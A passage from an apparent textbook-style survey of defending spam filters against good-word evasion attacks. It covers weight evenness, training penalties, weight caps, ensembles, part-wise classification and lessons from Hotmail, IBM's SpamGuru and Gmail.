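Spreading the weight makes the filter harder to evade, but it can also make the filter block legitimate mail that it used to deliver. A legitimate message that contains only the strongest good word used to get 3 points of credit and now gets 1.67. If it scored −1 before, it now scores +0.33 and is blocked. Messages that contain only one of the weakest words get more credit than before, but there are fewer of them, since each of those words occurs in 2.7% of legitimate mail and the strongest occurs in 17%. On average, the credit a legitimate message gets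 from the six words falls from 0.87 points to 0.65, while an undisguised spam still gets 0.10, so the filter is worse at telling the two apart.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed this tradeoff for linear filters that record whether each word is present. They advised designers not to overemphasize the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data, or underemphasize those that separate them only slightly.

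### Measuring evenness

Kolcz and Teo measured how concentrated a filter's weights are with a curve. Sort the weights by size, ignoring their signs, and let

F(k) = sum of the k largest weights / sum of all the weights

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(k), original weights | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F(k), even weights | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

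In the example, the curve also gives the hardness of evasion. The advert has to lose 6 of the 10 available points, so the hardness is the smallest k for which F(k) is at least 0.6. This is 3 for the original weights and 4 for the even ones.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, condensed the curve into one number for a filter with n features:

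E = [2/(n − 1)] × [n − ΣF(k)]

E is 0 if a single feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are the same size. The original six weights have an E of 0.72.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) present a simpler measure in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They divide the sum of the weights by n times the largest weight, which gives 10/(6 × 3), or 0.56, for the original weights and 1 for the even ones.

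The largest weight matters because it sets a lower bound on the spammer's work. If no single change lowers the score by more than m, then

changes needed ≥ score / m

For the even weights, the bound is 6/1.67 = 3.6, so the spammer needs at least four words. For the original weights, the bound is 2, but the spammer actually needs three words because they can add the −3 word only once. The bound also explains why Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter, which had no very strong good words, was harder to evade than their maximum entropy filter.

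Both evenness measures count every weight, including those of features the attacker can't change. When Demontis and colleagues tested detectors for malicious PDF files, one of their classifiers had less even weights than a standard SVM but was harder to evade, because the simulated attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any.

### Averaging filters that see different words

One of Kolcz and Teo's methods, called "averaging", trains many linear filters on the same mail but gives each one a different random selection of the words. The final weight of each word is its average over all L filters, counting 0 for any filter that didn't have the word:

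wᵢ = (1/L) Σ wᵢʲ, summed over filters j = 1 to L

Suppose "meeting" and "agenda" usually occur together in legitimate mail, and "meeting" is the slightly better clue. A filter with both words might give them weights of −3 and −0.5, because "agenda" adds little information beyond "meeting". A filter with only "agenda" might give it −3, and one with only "meeting" might give it −3.5. If each word is in a random half of the selections, the average weights are about −1.6 for "meeting" and −0.9 for "agenda". Averaging reduces the ratio between the two weights from six to less than two.

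This works for logistic regression and SVMs, which fit all their weights together. It would do very little for naive Bayes, which calculates each word's weight from that word's own counts. Leaving out "meeting" doesn't change the weight of "agenda", so averaging would shrink all the weights by about the same factor and leave them as uneven as before.

Training takes about L times as much work, but the averaged filter is still a single list of weights, so it classifies mail as fast as any other linear filter. Biggio and colleagues noticed that the method is almost the same as the random subspace method for building ensembles. They found that bagging, which varies the training messages instead of the features, can also even out the weights.

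Kolcz and Teo also proposed a way to score filters that emphasizes low false positive rates. The usual measure, the area under the ROC curve, averages the share of spam caught over all possible false positive rates. They used only the part of the curve from 0% to 10%, so a perfect filter scores 0.1. This is an improvement, but most of that range is still useless for a mail filter, because few people would keep one that blocked 5% of their legitimate mail.

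### Weights that people set by hand

SpamAssassin's developers were already spreading weight over features when Kolcz and Teo wrote. The program runs several hundred yes-or-no tests on each message and adds up the weights of the positive ones. Its developers take weights from a learning algorithm and adjust them by hand, because they don't consider the learned weights reliable enough.

Biggio and colleagues compared the default weights with weights that logistic regression and an SVM learned from 20,000 messages in the TREC 2007 collection. They used the 549 tests that came out positive for at least some of the mail. The middle column shows their scores converted into the average share of spam caught at false positive rates from 0% to 10%.

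| Weights | Spam caught without an attack | Evenness, E |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 97.4% | 0.601 |
| Logistic regression | 98.4% | 0.200 |
| SVM | 98.3% | 0.147 |

The hand-set weights were far more even and missed about 60% more spam than logistic regression did. The researchers suggest that the learning algorithms concentrated weight on nine tests linked to SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier because no other tests separated spam from legitimate mail nearly as well.

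Against a simulated spammer who knew every weight, the hand-set weights held up much better than either set of learned ones. But the advantage disappeared when the spammer had only a rough idea of which tests mattered most. When the spammer knew which changes would help but not how much, the learned weights did better.

The small example shows the same reversal. Four good words picked without knowing their weights get past the original filter 13 times out of 15, but they always get past the evenly weighted one. If a delivery is worth 5 units, a spammer who doesn't know the weights earns 1 unit per advert against the evenly weighted filter and at most 0.33 against the original. Even weights remove the advantage of knowing the weights, but they do so by making every good word equally effective, which helps spammers who would otherwise have to guess.

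On a real filter, a spammer who knows the weights needs to change far fewer words. Biggio and colleagues also trained a logistic regression filter on 20,000 words. A spammer who knew the weights could lower its average detection to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message. A spammer with a partly scrambled ranking of the words had to change more than 60, and one who picked words in random order had to change more than 400. An owner who can keep the weights secret therefore has less reason to even them out.

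### How the training penalty shapes the weights

Most linear filters are trained with a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from fitting chance patterns in the training mail. Globerson and Roweis point out that such penalties already spread weight somewhat, though without regard to any particular attack. Their own method instead trains against the deletion of whichever K features would hurt the filter most. How much a penalty spreads weight depends on its formula.

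Suppose two good words always occur together, and the filter needs a combined weight of −4 for them.

| Weights | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| −2 and −2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

A penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes is the same for both choices. If one word is a slightly better clue, training tends to give it all the weight, and a spammer can then gain 4 points by adding that word alone. The other two penalties favour the second choice, where the spammer must add both words to gain 4 points. The sum of squares is the standard SVM penalty.

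Demontis and colleagues explain which penalty suits which attacker using a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. Imagine an attacker who can change features by any amount, within a budget c. The largest possible fall in the score depends on what the budget limits:

| What the budget c limits | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|
| The total of all changes | c × largest weight |
| The straight-line distance from the original | c × √(sum of squared weights) |
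| The change to each feature separately | c × sum of the weights' sizes |

In the first case, the attacker puts the entire change into the feature with the largest weight. In the third, the attacker changes every feature as much as possible, so every weight contributes. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, training against the worst alterations of a given kind is equivalent to ordinary training with the matching quantity as the penalty.

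A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible resembles the first attacker, so the owner should penalize the largest weight. The match isn't exact when a filter only records whether words are present, because the spammer can't make all the changes by repeating one word. The third attacker is more common with images, where small changes to every pixel can go unnoticed. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) found in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* that sparsity (having mostly zeros) helps against such changes to pictures of handwritten digits.

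Demontis and colleagues tested the penalties on TREC 2007 mail, using 200 words as features and a total of 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, divided between training and testing. Their simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or remove words. The filter trained with a penalty on the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the spammer changed more words.

Unfortunately, that penalty gives nearly every feature some weight, and a filter with many zero weights needs less memory and time. The researchers therefore proposed a mixture, which they call the octagonal penalty:

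(1 − ρ) × sum of sizes + ρ × largest size

Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 makes the filter more secure but less sparse. In tests, the mixture gave much sparser filters that were still reasonably hard to evade. The same trade-off affects Sculley and Cormack's mini-filters, which save memory by using very few features.

Settings other than the penalty also matter. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) report in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* that penalizing the two kinds of error unequally can make a classifier even harder to evade, by fitting its boundary more closely around legitimate data. A spam filter trained this way might block more legitimate messages that are unusual.

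### Putting a cap on every weight

An owner can also cap the size of the weights. In the running example, capping the good words' weights just below 2 is enough to make the spammer add a fourth word. With weights of −1.9, −1.9, −1.9, −1, −1 and −1, the best three words lower the score by 5.7, which falls short. Legitimate mail keeps an average credit of 0.67 points, slightly more than with even weights.

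Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this idea to Drebin, a program that detects malicious Android apps. Drebin uses a linear SVM with yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. They kept the SVM's usual training problem and added one condition for every feature k:

lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit

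The training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps and resets any weight that crosses a limit to that limit. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a later version that also clips the weights during training.

The researchers had 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, using 10,000 features. They chose the limits by simulating attacks on held-out apps, but gave security a small weight in that choice to avoid losing too much ordinary accuracy. They set every classifier to flag 1% of harmless apps.

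Against an attacker who knew all the weights, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after 2 changes per app, while the capped version's fell that far only after 15. That is 7.5 times as many changes, though the researchers call it an improvement of about ten times. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the capped one. Without an attack, the capped version detected only slightly fewer malicious apps than the ordinary one.

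They also tested averaging 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features and 80% of the training apps, which is close to Kolcz and Teo's method. The averaged classifier had the best detection rate without an attack, over 96%, but its largest weight was about 1 and it was easier to evade than the capped version. Averaging seems better when attacks are rare, and capping when attackers know the filter well.

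The upper and lower limits on the weights can differ in size. In the Android tests, the tuning procedure allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness, and the simulated attacker switched from mostly adding features to mostly removing them. A mail filter's owner might want the same, since spammers usually find it easier to add a good word than to disguise the product's name.

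### When does spreading the weight help?

Even weights are the right target only if every change takes the spammer about the same effort. Suppose the strongest good word in the example is a private nickname that takes 3 units of effort to discover, and the other five words take 1 unit each. With even weights, the spammer ignores the nickname and adds four of the others for 4 units. The owner can instead make each weight proportional to the effort its word requires, which gives −3.75 for the nickname and −1.25 for each of the others. The total is still −10, but every successful disguise now takes at least 5 units.

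Demontis and colleagues suggest giving more weight to features that are harder to manipulate, if the designer can identify them. They think it may often be more practical to assume that all features are equally hard to manipulate. If a designer gives a feature more weight in the mistaken belief that it is hard to change, an attacker can evade the filter more easily by changing it.

Even weights also help only if the spammer has to change the features one at a time. Suppose the six good words form three common two-word phrases, and adding a phrase takes 1 unit of effort. With even weights, each phrase lowers the score by 3.33, so the spammer can get the advert through with two phrases, or 2 units. Spreading weight between two words that are always added together gives no protection. SpamAssassin's nine strongest tests have a similar weakness, since they all depend on the same text classifier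 and good words might change several of them at once.

In Android apps, the connections between features can instead hinder the attacker. Adding an unused permission is easy, but removing a suspicious function call, or making a mistake in the code that hides it, can break the app. An attacker who has to change fifteen features therefore has more chances to break the malware. Adding fifteen ordinary words to an email doesn't stop a link from working, so the Android results probably overstate how much the same cap would help a mail filter.

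Finally, even weights help only if the spammer can't add unlimited good words at little cost. If pasting in a paragraph with all six words costs 1 unit in total, the advert scores −4 under both the original and the even weights, and the spammer earns 3 units either way. Evening out the weights changes how much the spammer gains from the first few words, but not the total gain from adding all six.

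With thousands of words, spreading the weight may even help this spammer. Ordinary words that had no weight acquire small negative weights, and a page copied from a newspaper contains many of them. The owner would have to limit the total credit that good words can give. Reducing the six weights to a total of −5.9 would leave the advert at +0.1 even with all six added, but the strongest word would then give a legitimate message 1.77 points of credit instead of 3.

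Demontis and colleagues saw the same limit with Android malware. After enough changes, the malicious apps had almost the same features as harmless ones, and no choice of weights could have separated them. For that case, they advised finding features that attackers can't change so easily.

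## Combining several classifiers

If a filter's owner finds features that spammers can't easily change, they can train a separate classifier on those features and combine its output with the existing filter's. This combination is called a multiple classifier system, or ensemble, and its classifiers are called members. A member can be as simple as a check for one keyword, so SpamAssassin counts as an ensemble with several hundred members.

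People build ensembles because an ensemble may make fewer mistakes on ordinary mail, be harder to evade, and be less affected when a spammer evades one member. An ensemble can have any of these advantages without the others, and which ones it has depends largely on how it combines its members.

### Adding, voting and vetoing

Suppose the owner in the running example splits the filter into three classifiers. Each uses two of the six good words and some of the evidence that the advert is spam.

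| Member | Score of the bare advert | Weights of its good words | Words needed to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −3, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | +3 | −2, −1 | 2 |
| 3 | +2 | −2, −1 | 1 |

The owner can block a message if the members' scores add up to more than zero, if most members score it above zero, or if any member does. The last column below assumes that each member wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail and that the members' mistakes are independent.

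| Rule | Words needed | Spammer's gain | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 3 | 1 | depends on the size of the scores |
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Block if any member objects | 4 | 0 | 3% |

Adding the members' scores gives back the original filter, as it does whenever the members are linear. The −3 word brings member 1 down to −2, and the spammer can use that surplus to offset member 2, which still flags the message after one added word. Under a majority vote, the spammer needs to get past only members 1 and 3. If any single member can block the message, the spammer has to get past all three, and a surplus in one doesn't help against another.

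The vote is much more accurate on legitimate mail than any single classifier, but the advert is easier to disguise from it than from the original filter.

The "any" rule is harder to evade partly because it blocks more messages, both spam and legitimate. It blocks every message that the other two rules block, since the total can't be above zero unless at least one member's score is. To get false positives back down to 1%, the owner has to adjust each member to block only about one legitimate message in 300. If that means raising each member's cut-off from 0 to 1, the advert passes member 1 unaltered, and one word is enough to get it past each of the others. The spammer then needs two words in total, fewer than against the original filter.

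### Fewer mistakes on ordinary mail

There is strong evidence that combining filters improves accuracy. *On-line Spam Filter Fusion* (Lynam and Cormack, 2006) combined the outputs of 53 filters that 17 organisations had entered in the 2005 TREC competition. The test mail came from four collections totalling 318,482 messages.

Their simplest method used the share of filters that called a message spam. They also wanted to average the filters' scores, but each filter used its own scale. They therefore converted each score s by looking at how the same filter had scored earlier messages:

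L = ln [(earlier spam scoring s or less + ε) / (earlier legitimate mail scoring s or more + ε)]

The constant ε prevents division by zero. If 1,000 earlier spams scored no higher than the new message and 10 earlier legitimate messages scored no lower, L is ln 100, or about 4.6. The researchers either averaged these values over all the filters or trained another classifier to weight them, a method called stacking.

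| Method | Spam missed when blocking 0.1% of legitimate mail |
|---|---|
| Best single filter | 3.78% |
| Average of L | 1.78% |
| Vote | 1.66% |
| Stacking with an SVM | 1.29% |
| Stacking with logistic regression | 1.20% |

The comparison favors the single filter, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. Voting more than halved the missed spam even though some of the 53 filters were very poor. Stacking seemed to help further only in very large collections.

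Combining as few as two filters can help. On the largest collection, the best single filter missed 10.3% of spam. A weighted pair chosen using a different collection missed 4.4%, and a set of 23 filters missed 3.8%.

These filters came from independent developers and presumably made fairly different mistakes. But nobody altered the spam to get it past the combination, so the experiment measures accuracy and provides very little evidence about evasion.

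### Adding members to SpamAssassin

Designers of security systems had long argued, on intuition, that several classifiers must be harder to evade than one. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, examined this claim with a model and experiments, using SpamAssassin and mail from TREC 2007.

They began with an owner who adds new members and leaves the old ones and the threshold t alone. In their model, lowering a message's total score by one point costs the spammer one unit, so the cheapest disguise costs

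total score of the original message − t

Adding a well-trained classifier to an ensemble usually raises the score the ensemble gives to spam. The changes a spammer previously made to get a message past the filter may then fail, and finding new ones may take more effort than delivering the message is worth.

To test this, the researchers switched on 619 of SpamAssassin's tests in six batches. The documentation didn't give the date of each test, so they divided most of the tests alphabetically rather than in the order the developers had added them. After each batch, they measured how well the previous disguises worked and then let the spammer find the best new ones.

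Disguising messages helped the spammer less as the number of tests grew. Once the filter had more than 319 tests, a spammer who kept using the previous disguises did worse than one who used none, because most of the messages no longer got through and the changes still lowered the spammer's payoff. The filter's own payoff, which counted a false positive as ten times as bad as a missed spam, rose with every batch except one.

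The results depend heavily on how the model measures the effort of evasion, which it sets at one unit for each point removed from a message's score. SpamAssassin blocks messages at 5 points, so in the model a spammer who gains 1 unit from a delivery would never disguise a message that scores 6 or more. Evading a 3-point test for a header flaw takes 3 units of effort, even if the spammer could fix the flaw in every message by changing one setting. Biggio and colleagues conceded in 2010 that this line of work had relied on unrealistic assumptions and had not led to clear conclusions.

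### Dividing the same features among members

The 2009 study also tested whether an owner could make a filter harder to evade without adding features. The researchers trained one SVM on 549 SpamAssassin tests and compared it with ensembles of 3 and 11 members. In each ensemble, one member was SpamAssassin's text classifier and the others were SVMs, among which the researchers randomly divided the remaining tests. The ensembles blocked a message if any member classified it as spam.

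When the spammer could switch off only one test per message, the single SVM missed about 70% of spam and the ensembles missed 35–45%. Evading an ensemble took up to twice as many changes on average.

On untouched mail, the ensembles blocked more legitimate messages and missed more spam. The researchers had tried to prevent the extra false positives by training each SVM in the ensembles as if one were 1,000 times as bad as a missed spam, compared with 100 times for the single SVM. Even so, the ensembles did two to three times worse on a combined measure:

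100 × false positive rate + share of spam missed

Biggio and colleagues describe the single SVM's advantage as slight, but an owner who cares mainly about false positives might well disagree.

It is also unclear how much the number of members mattered. The single SVM probably relied heavily on the nine tests linked to the text classifier, as the learned filters in the group's later study did, so losing one of those tests would do a lot of damage. The ensembles kept the text classifier separate from everything else, which may be why three members gave about as much protection as eleven.

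### Ensembles that turn into a single filter

By 2010, Biggio and colleagues questioned the claim that attackers have to beat several classifiers in an ensemble. They tested whether bagging (varying the training messages) and random subspaces (varying the features) make evasion harder by evening out the feature weights. As in Kolcz and Teo's method, averaging the classifiers produces a single linear filter, so the spammer faces only one classifier.

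The table gives each filter's evenness, E. Each ensemble had 20 members, each trained on a sample half the size of the training set or on half the features.

| Filter | One classifier | Bagging | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Words, SVM | 0.233 | 0.265 | 0.248 |
| SpamAssassin tests, logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.271 |
| SpamAssassin tests, SVM | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.365 |

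For the filters that used words, bagging always made evasion harder for a spammer who knew the weights, and it slightly improved accuracy on unaltered mail. Random subspaces helped logistic regression a little, except when the ensemble had only five members. They never made the SVM harder to evade, even when they slightly evened out its weights.

The SpamAssassin results were almost the reverse. Bagging made little difference, while random subspaces nearly always helped. The likely reason is that a few tests dominate in SpamAssassin. Every bagged classifier is trained on those dominant tests and relies on them. With random subspaces, some classifiers lack most of them and have to learn from the remaining tests.

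Some of the random subspace ensembles resisted heavy attacks as well as SpamAssassin's hand-set weights did. The SVM ensemble in the table caught slightly less unmodified spam than a single SVM, with an average of 97.3% compared with 98.3% at false positive rates up to 10%. But it was the only combination of method and classifier that significantly improved SpamAssassin against a spammer who only partly knew the weights.

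### Enclosing the legitimate mail

A filter trained on spam and legitimate mail learns to separate the messages it has seen, so it may not block a message that resembles neither kind. If a spammer adds 300 words typical of legitimate mail to an advert, a linear filter may give it an extremely low spam score, even though no real correspondent would write such a message.

A one-class classifier could catch such a message. It learns what one kind of mail looks like and rejects whatever is too different. But on its own it usually makes more mistakes on unaltered messages, because it doesn't use information about the other kind.

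In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) combined a two-class SVM with two one-class SVMs, one trained on legitimate mail and the other on spam. A fourth classifier takes only their scores as input and learns which combinations legitimate mail produces. The system blocks messages with unusual combinations.

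The spam experiment used 5,000 TREC 2007 emails, with 500 words as features, and considered only false positive rates below 1%. Without an attack, the combined system was about as accurate as the two-class SVM, while the one-class SVMs did very badly. When a simulated spammer changed words, the combined system's detection rate fell more slowly, whether the spammer knew the whole system or had trained a copy on 500 messages labelled by it.

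They saw a similar pattern with malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. The combined system was slightly less accurate than the two-class SVM on unaltered files but much better under attack. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020), in *Improving the security of image manipulation detection through one-and-a-half-class multiple classification*, later used the design to detect resized, filtered and contrast-enhanced images. They also found better security with a negligible loss of accuracy, but had difficulty training the one-class members.

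The spam result probably overstates the combined system's advantage somewhat. The simulated spammer could easily find the best changes against the linear SVM. The combined system has a curved boundary, so the spammer had to search step by step and could get stuck before finding the best changes. A better search might narrow the gap.

Enclosing legitimate mail also depends on that mail continuing to look the same. The researchers split their messages at random into training and test sets, so both came from the same period. A user who changes jobs or starts writing in another language would receive legitimate mail unlike the old mail, and this system might block more of it than an ordinary filter would.

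### Judging parts of a message separately

An ensemble can also apply one classifier to several parts of a message. A block of good words at the end of an advert then can't make up for the sales pitch at the top. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, built a filter that treats a message as legitimate only if all its parts are:

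P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

If the top half has a 90% probability of being spam and the bottom half 5%, the whole message has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, or 90.5%. This is a gradual version of blocking a message if any member of an ensemble classifies it as spam. The training data label only whole messages, as spam or legitimate, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the combined probabilities fit those labels.

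The researchers tried four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half. Another sorts the words into typical spam words, neutral words and good words, and classifies each group separately. The other two compare the message with the average spam and the average legitimate message.

They tested the filters on 36,674 messages from 2006, training on each period's mail and testing on the next. They then added up to 500 good words to half of the spam:

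| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression on whole messages | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| SVM on whole messages | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes on whole messages | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half the spam contained added words, so naive Bayes was probably missing nearly all of that half. Sorting the words worked much better because added good words went into the good-word group and didn't change the spam words' score. The filter did this without training on any disguised spam.

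Good words carry information that a filter needs to classify ordinary mail. When Jorgensen and colleagues removed the neutral and good words, added words had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of spam.

Spammers can easily defeat a defense that splits messages in half. Inserting three good words before and after every six words of the advert reduced detection from 67.3% to 50.6%. Adding a long enough block of good words at the end also works, because the midpoint of the message then falls inside the block, and the half containing the advert also contains many good words.

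Sorting the words doesn't have this weakness, but it relies heavily on recognizing spam words, and the experiment didn't include misspelled ones. Even without misspellings, detection fell to 74.3% when a spammer who knew the training mail added every useful good word to all the spam, and 23% of blocked messages were legitimate. The researchers considered all their filters defeated in that test, though logistic regression on whole messages caught only 5.7% of the spam.

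For the main results, the researchers also set each filter so that one in ten blocked messages was legitimate, which is far too many false positives. Judging parts of a message separately may make this harder to fix, because a friend's email that quotes an advert contains a part that looks like spam.

### When a spammer beats one member

Suppose a spammer finds a way to make one classifier give any advert a very low spam score. If any single classifier can block a message, the others can still block the advert. Under a majority vote, the spammer has one fewer classifier to fool. Adding the scores is the riskiest rule, since a low enough score from one classifier can cancel out high scores from all the others.

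Work on biometric systems, which identify people by features such as face and fingerprints, suggests that this danger is real. Biggio and colleagues cite work showing that an impostor can fool a system that combines several traits by faking just one, although designers expected that an impostor would have to fake several.

An owner who adds up the members' scores can limit the damage by setting a floor under each score. With a floor of 0, the total is above zero exactly when at least one member's score is, so the filter blocks a message if any member would. A slightly lower floor, such as −0.5, is a compromise. In the running example, the three strongest words then leave the members at −0.5, +1 and 0, so the filter still blocks the advert and the spammer needs a fourth word. But a legitimate message with scores of +0.4, −2 and −1 totals −0.6 and passes, whereas the "any" rule would block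 it.

### When one disguise beats several

The false positive rates in the voting example assumed that members make independent mistakes. The same assumption often lies behind the claim that ensembles are hard to evade. If two members each miss a share q of disguised spam, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two classifiers each miss 30% of spam, the share missed by both is 9% when their failures are independent and 19.5% when the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5. If they always fail on the same messages, the share is 30%, and the second classifier catches nothing that the first misses.

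Classifiers trained on the same mail are likely to fail on the same attacks, because almost any learning algorithm will pick out many of the same good words, as Lowd and Meek's two filters did. Combining different algorithms that use the same words may therefore improve accuracy without adding much protection.

Tests on ordinary mail can't show how independent the combined filters are under attack. The filters in Lynam and Cormack's study could make different mistakes on spam that nobody had written to fool all of them, yet all let through an advert padded with a page of newspaper text. A spammer who knows which filters are combined will look for messages that they all miss.

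*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, 2017) reports the same problem in neural networks, where inputs altered to fool one network often fool others too. Even networks trained to resist direct attacks remained highly vulnerable to inputs prepared using a different network.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied two combinations of defenses designed to work together and one combination of three independent defenses. They concluded that combining weak defenses isn't enough to provide a strong one.

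An ensemble can include classifiers that check the sending server and the linked site. Adding words to a message doesn't affect these checks. To evade them, the spammer has to find another server and another site, which is harder than pasting in a paragraph.

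## What lasted in deployed mail systems

Most of the experiments so far used stored mail and simulated spammers, but companies that run mail systems face real spammers, who can respond when a filter changes. Microsoft, IBM and Google have each described parts of their filters, and these descriptions include several of the defenses. It is harder to find out how much each defense achieved, because operators publish few measurements and spammers' responses can make a successful defense look useless.

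### Retraining at Hotmail

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. The filter worked for a while because spam was fairly static, according to *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007). Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless words to add.

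Microsoft responded to spammers by collecting more labels and updating its filters faster. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. Lowd and Meek's training data came from this scheme. Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour, even on more than a million messages.

Besides an hour of training, the filter needed labelled examples of each new attack. Hotmail may have received more than a billion spam messages a day, in which case volunteers would have labelled at most about one message in 10,000. If Microsoft sampled evenly from all incoming mail, a campaign of a million messages would have produced up to 100 labels, and a campaign of 10,000 might have produced only one.

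Keeping the filter secret didn't help Hotmail much. Spammers easily opened accounts there and sent test messages until they knew how to beat the filter. Some also watched their test accounts during a campaign and changed the message if it stopped arriving. Hotmail's advantage was that it could quickly combine information about hundreds of millions of users.

Goodman and colleagues report that some techniques worked well on a broad range of old mail, but that spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying them. The researchers don't name the techniques or say how much gain remained. Even so, this is a good reason to be careful with every result in the earlier sections that comes from stored mail.

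They also compared old and new filters on old and new mail, and found no material difference related to the age of the mail. Yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old, a larger effect than Martins da Cruz and Cormack later measured. This may be because spammers rotate between tricks without getting better overall. In that case, retraining keeps a filter from falling behind but never puts it permanently ahead of spammers.

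Microsoft's choice of learning algorithm may have made its filter easier to evade. Goodman and colleagues write that logistic regression and support vector machines can halve the spam that gets past a naive Bayes filter. But in Lowd and Meek's tests, logistic regression was easier to evade than naive Bayes. A company might reasonably accept this if it retrains every few hours, but probably shouldn't if it retrains once a year.

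### When a defense has nothing left to catch

In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes. Readers still saw the word "free", but a filter that didn't decode the message processed the codes instead. The trick is easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters. Spammers stopped using it shortly after Hotmail and others began detecting it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%.

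Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with HTML comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to do this, and some are hard to detect. The two tricks together affected at most 12% of spam in 2003 and 15% in 2004, so the new detector had eliminated one disguise without reducing the share of disguised spam.

The detector's contribution is hard to measure. By 2004 spammers had almost stopped using the trick it caught, so an engineer who switched it off would have seen no immediate loss. But spammers would probably have returned to the trick once they noticed that it worked again.

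A randomized trial wouldn't fully solve this problem. Suppose an operator leaves a new defense off for a random 1% of accounts. Spammers write their messages to get past the filter on the other 99%. If they drop a trick because the defense catches it, the unprotected accounts stop receiving it too, so the trial shows no benefit. The trial also shows no benefit if spammers have learned to get around the defense. To tell these cases apart, the operator would have to find out what spammers switched to and whether it cost them more or sold less.

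### Combining filters at IBM

IBM built an ensemble for company mail. *SpamGuru* (Segal, Crawford and colleagues, 2004) describes a series of filters that check the sender's server, consult lists of trusted and blocked senders, look for near-copies of known spam, and classify the text in several ways. eWeek's *IBM Research Joins Fight Against Spam* (2004) reported that IBM planned to include the ensemble in the second version of its Lotus Workplace Messaging product.

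SpamGuru computes a weighted sum of its classifiers' scores. The researchers evaluated this on 173,000 messages, about 130,000 of them spam, that had passed through a pilot server for 200 IBM users over several days. They trained on a random half of the messages and tested on the other half.

| Classifier | Spam caught, 0.1% false positives | Spam caught, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 91.3% | could not reach this rate |
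| Chung-Kwei, which finds character sequences typical of spam | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes and a linear classifier | 95.1% | 88.6% |
| All five | 98.1% | 95.8% |

At the 0.1% setting, the combination missed less than half as much spam as the best single classifier. The results at 0.01% are much less certain because the test half contained only about 21,500 legitimate messages, and 0.01% of those is about two.

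Segal and colleagues also expected the combination to be robust, since a new trick was unlikely to get past all the filters at once. The experiment didn't test this, because the random split put messages from the same few days in both halves. The classifiers had probably already seen examples of many of the campaigns they were tested on.

To save computing time, a classifier can deliver a message immediately, without running the classifiers that come after it, if the message's spam score is below a set threshold. A spammer who adds enough good words to get a low score from the naive Bayes classifier could therefore skip three later ones, including Chung-Kwei. The owner can prevent this by setting the threshold so low that almost no message scores below it, but then more messages have to go through every filter.

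Other parts of SpamGuru were a direct response to spammers. One component works out what a reader will see, so that hidden text can be ignored. It passes on both this version and the original, because attempts to hide text are strong evidence of spam.

Goodman and colleagues give a more specific argument for combining filters. A spammer who finds a weakness in a learned filter can exploit it in millions of identical messages. A matching filter, which looks for copies of known spam, misses the first message but catches the repeats. To evade both, the spammer has to find a message that gets past the learned filter, then vary it so that the copies don't match but still get past. This argument is more convincing than counting classifiers, because evading each filter takes a different technique. Spammers responded by putting adverts in images surrounded by random, harmless text, and later randomized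 the images too.

Gmail also combines several kinds of filter. Neil Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, told VentureBeat (*Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day*, 2019) that Google had been using both learned models and rules. 9to5Google (2024) reports that a newer model acts as a "supervisor" for the existing ones and evaluates hundreds of signals when they flag a risky message. Ensembles have lasted in practice, but the published measurements support their accuracy much better than their resistance to spammers who know about them.

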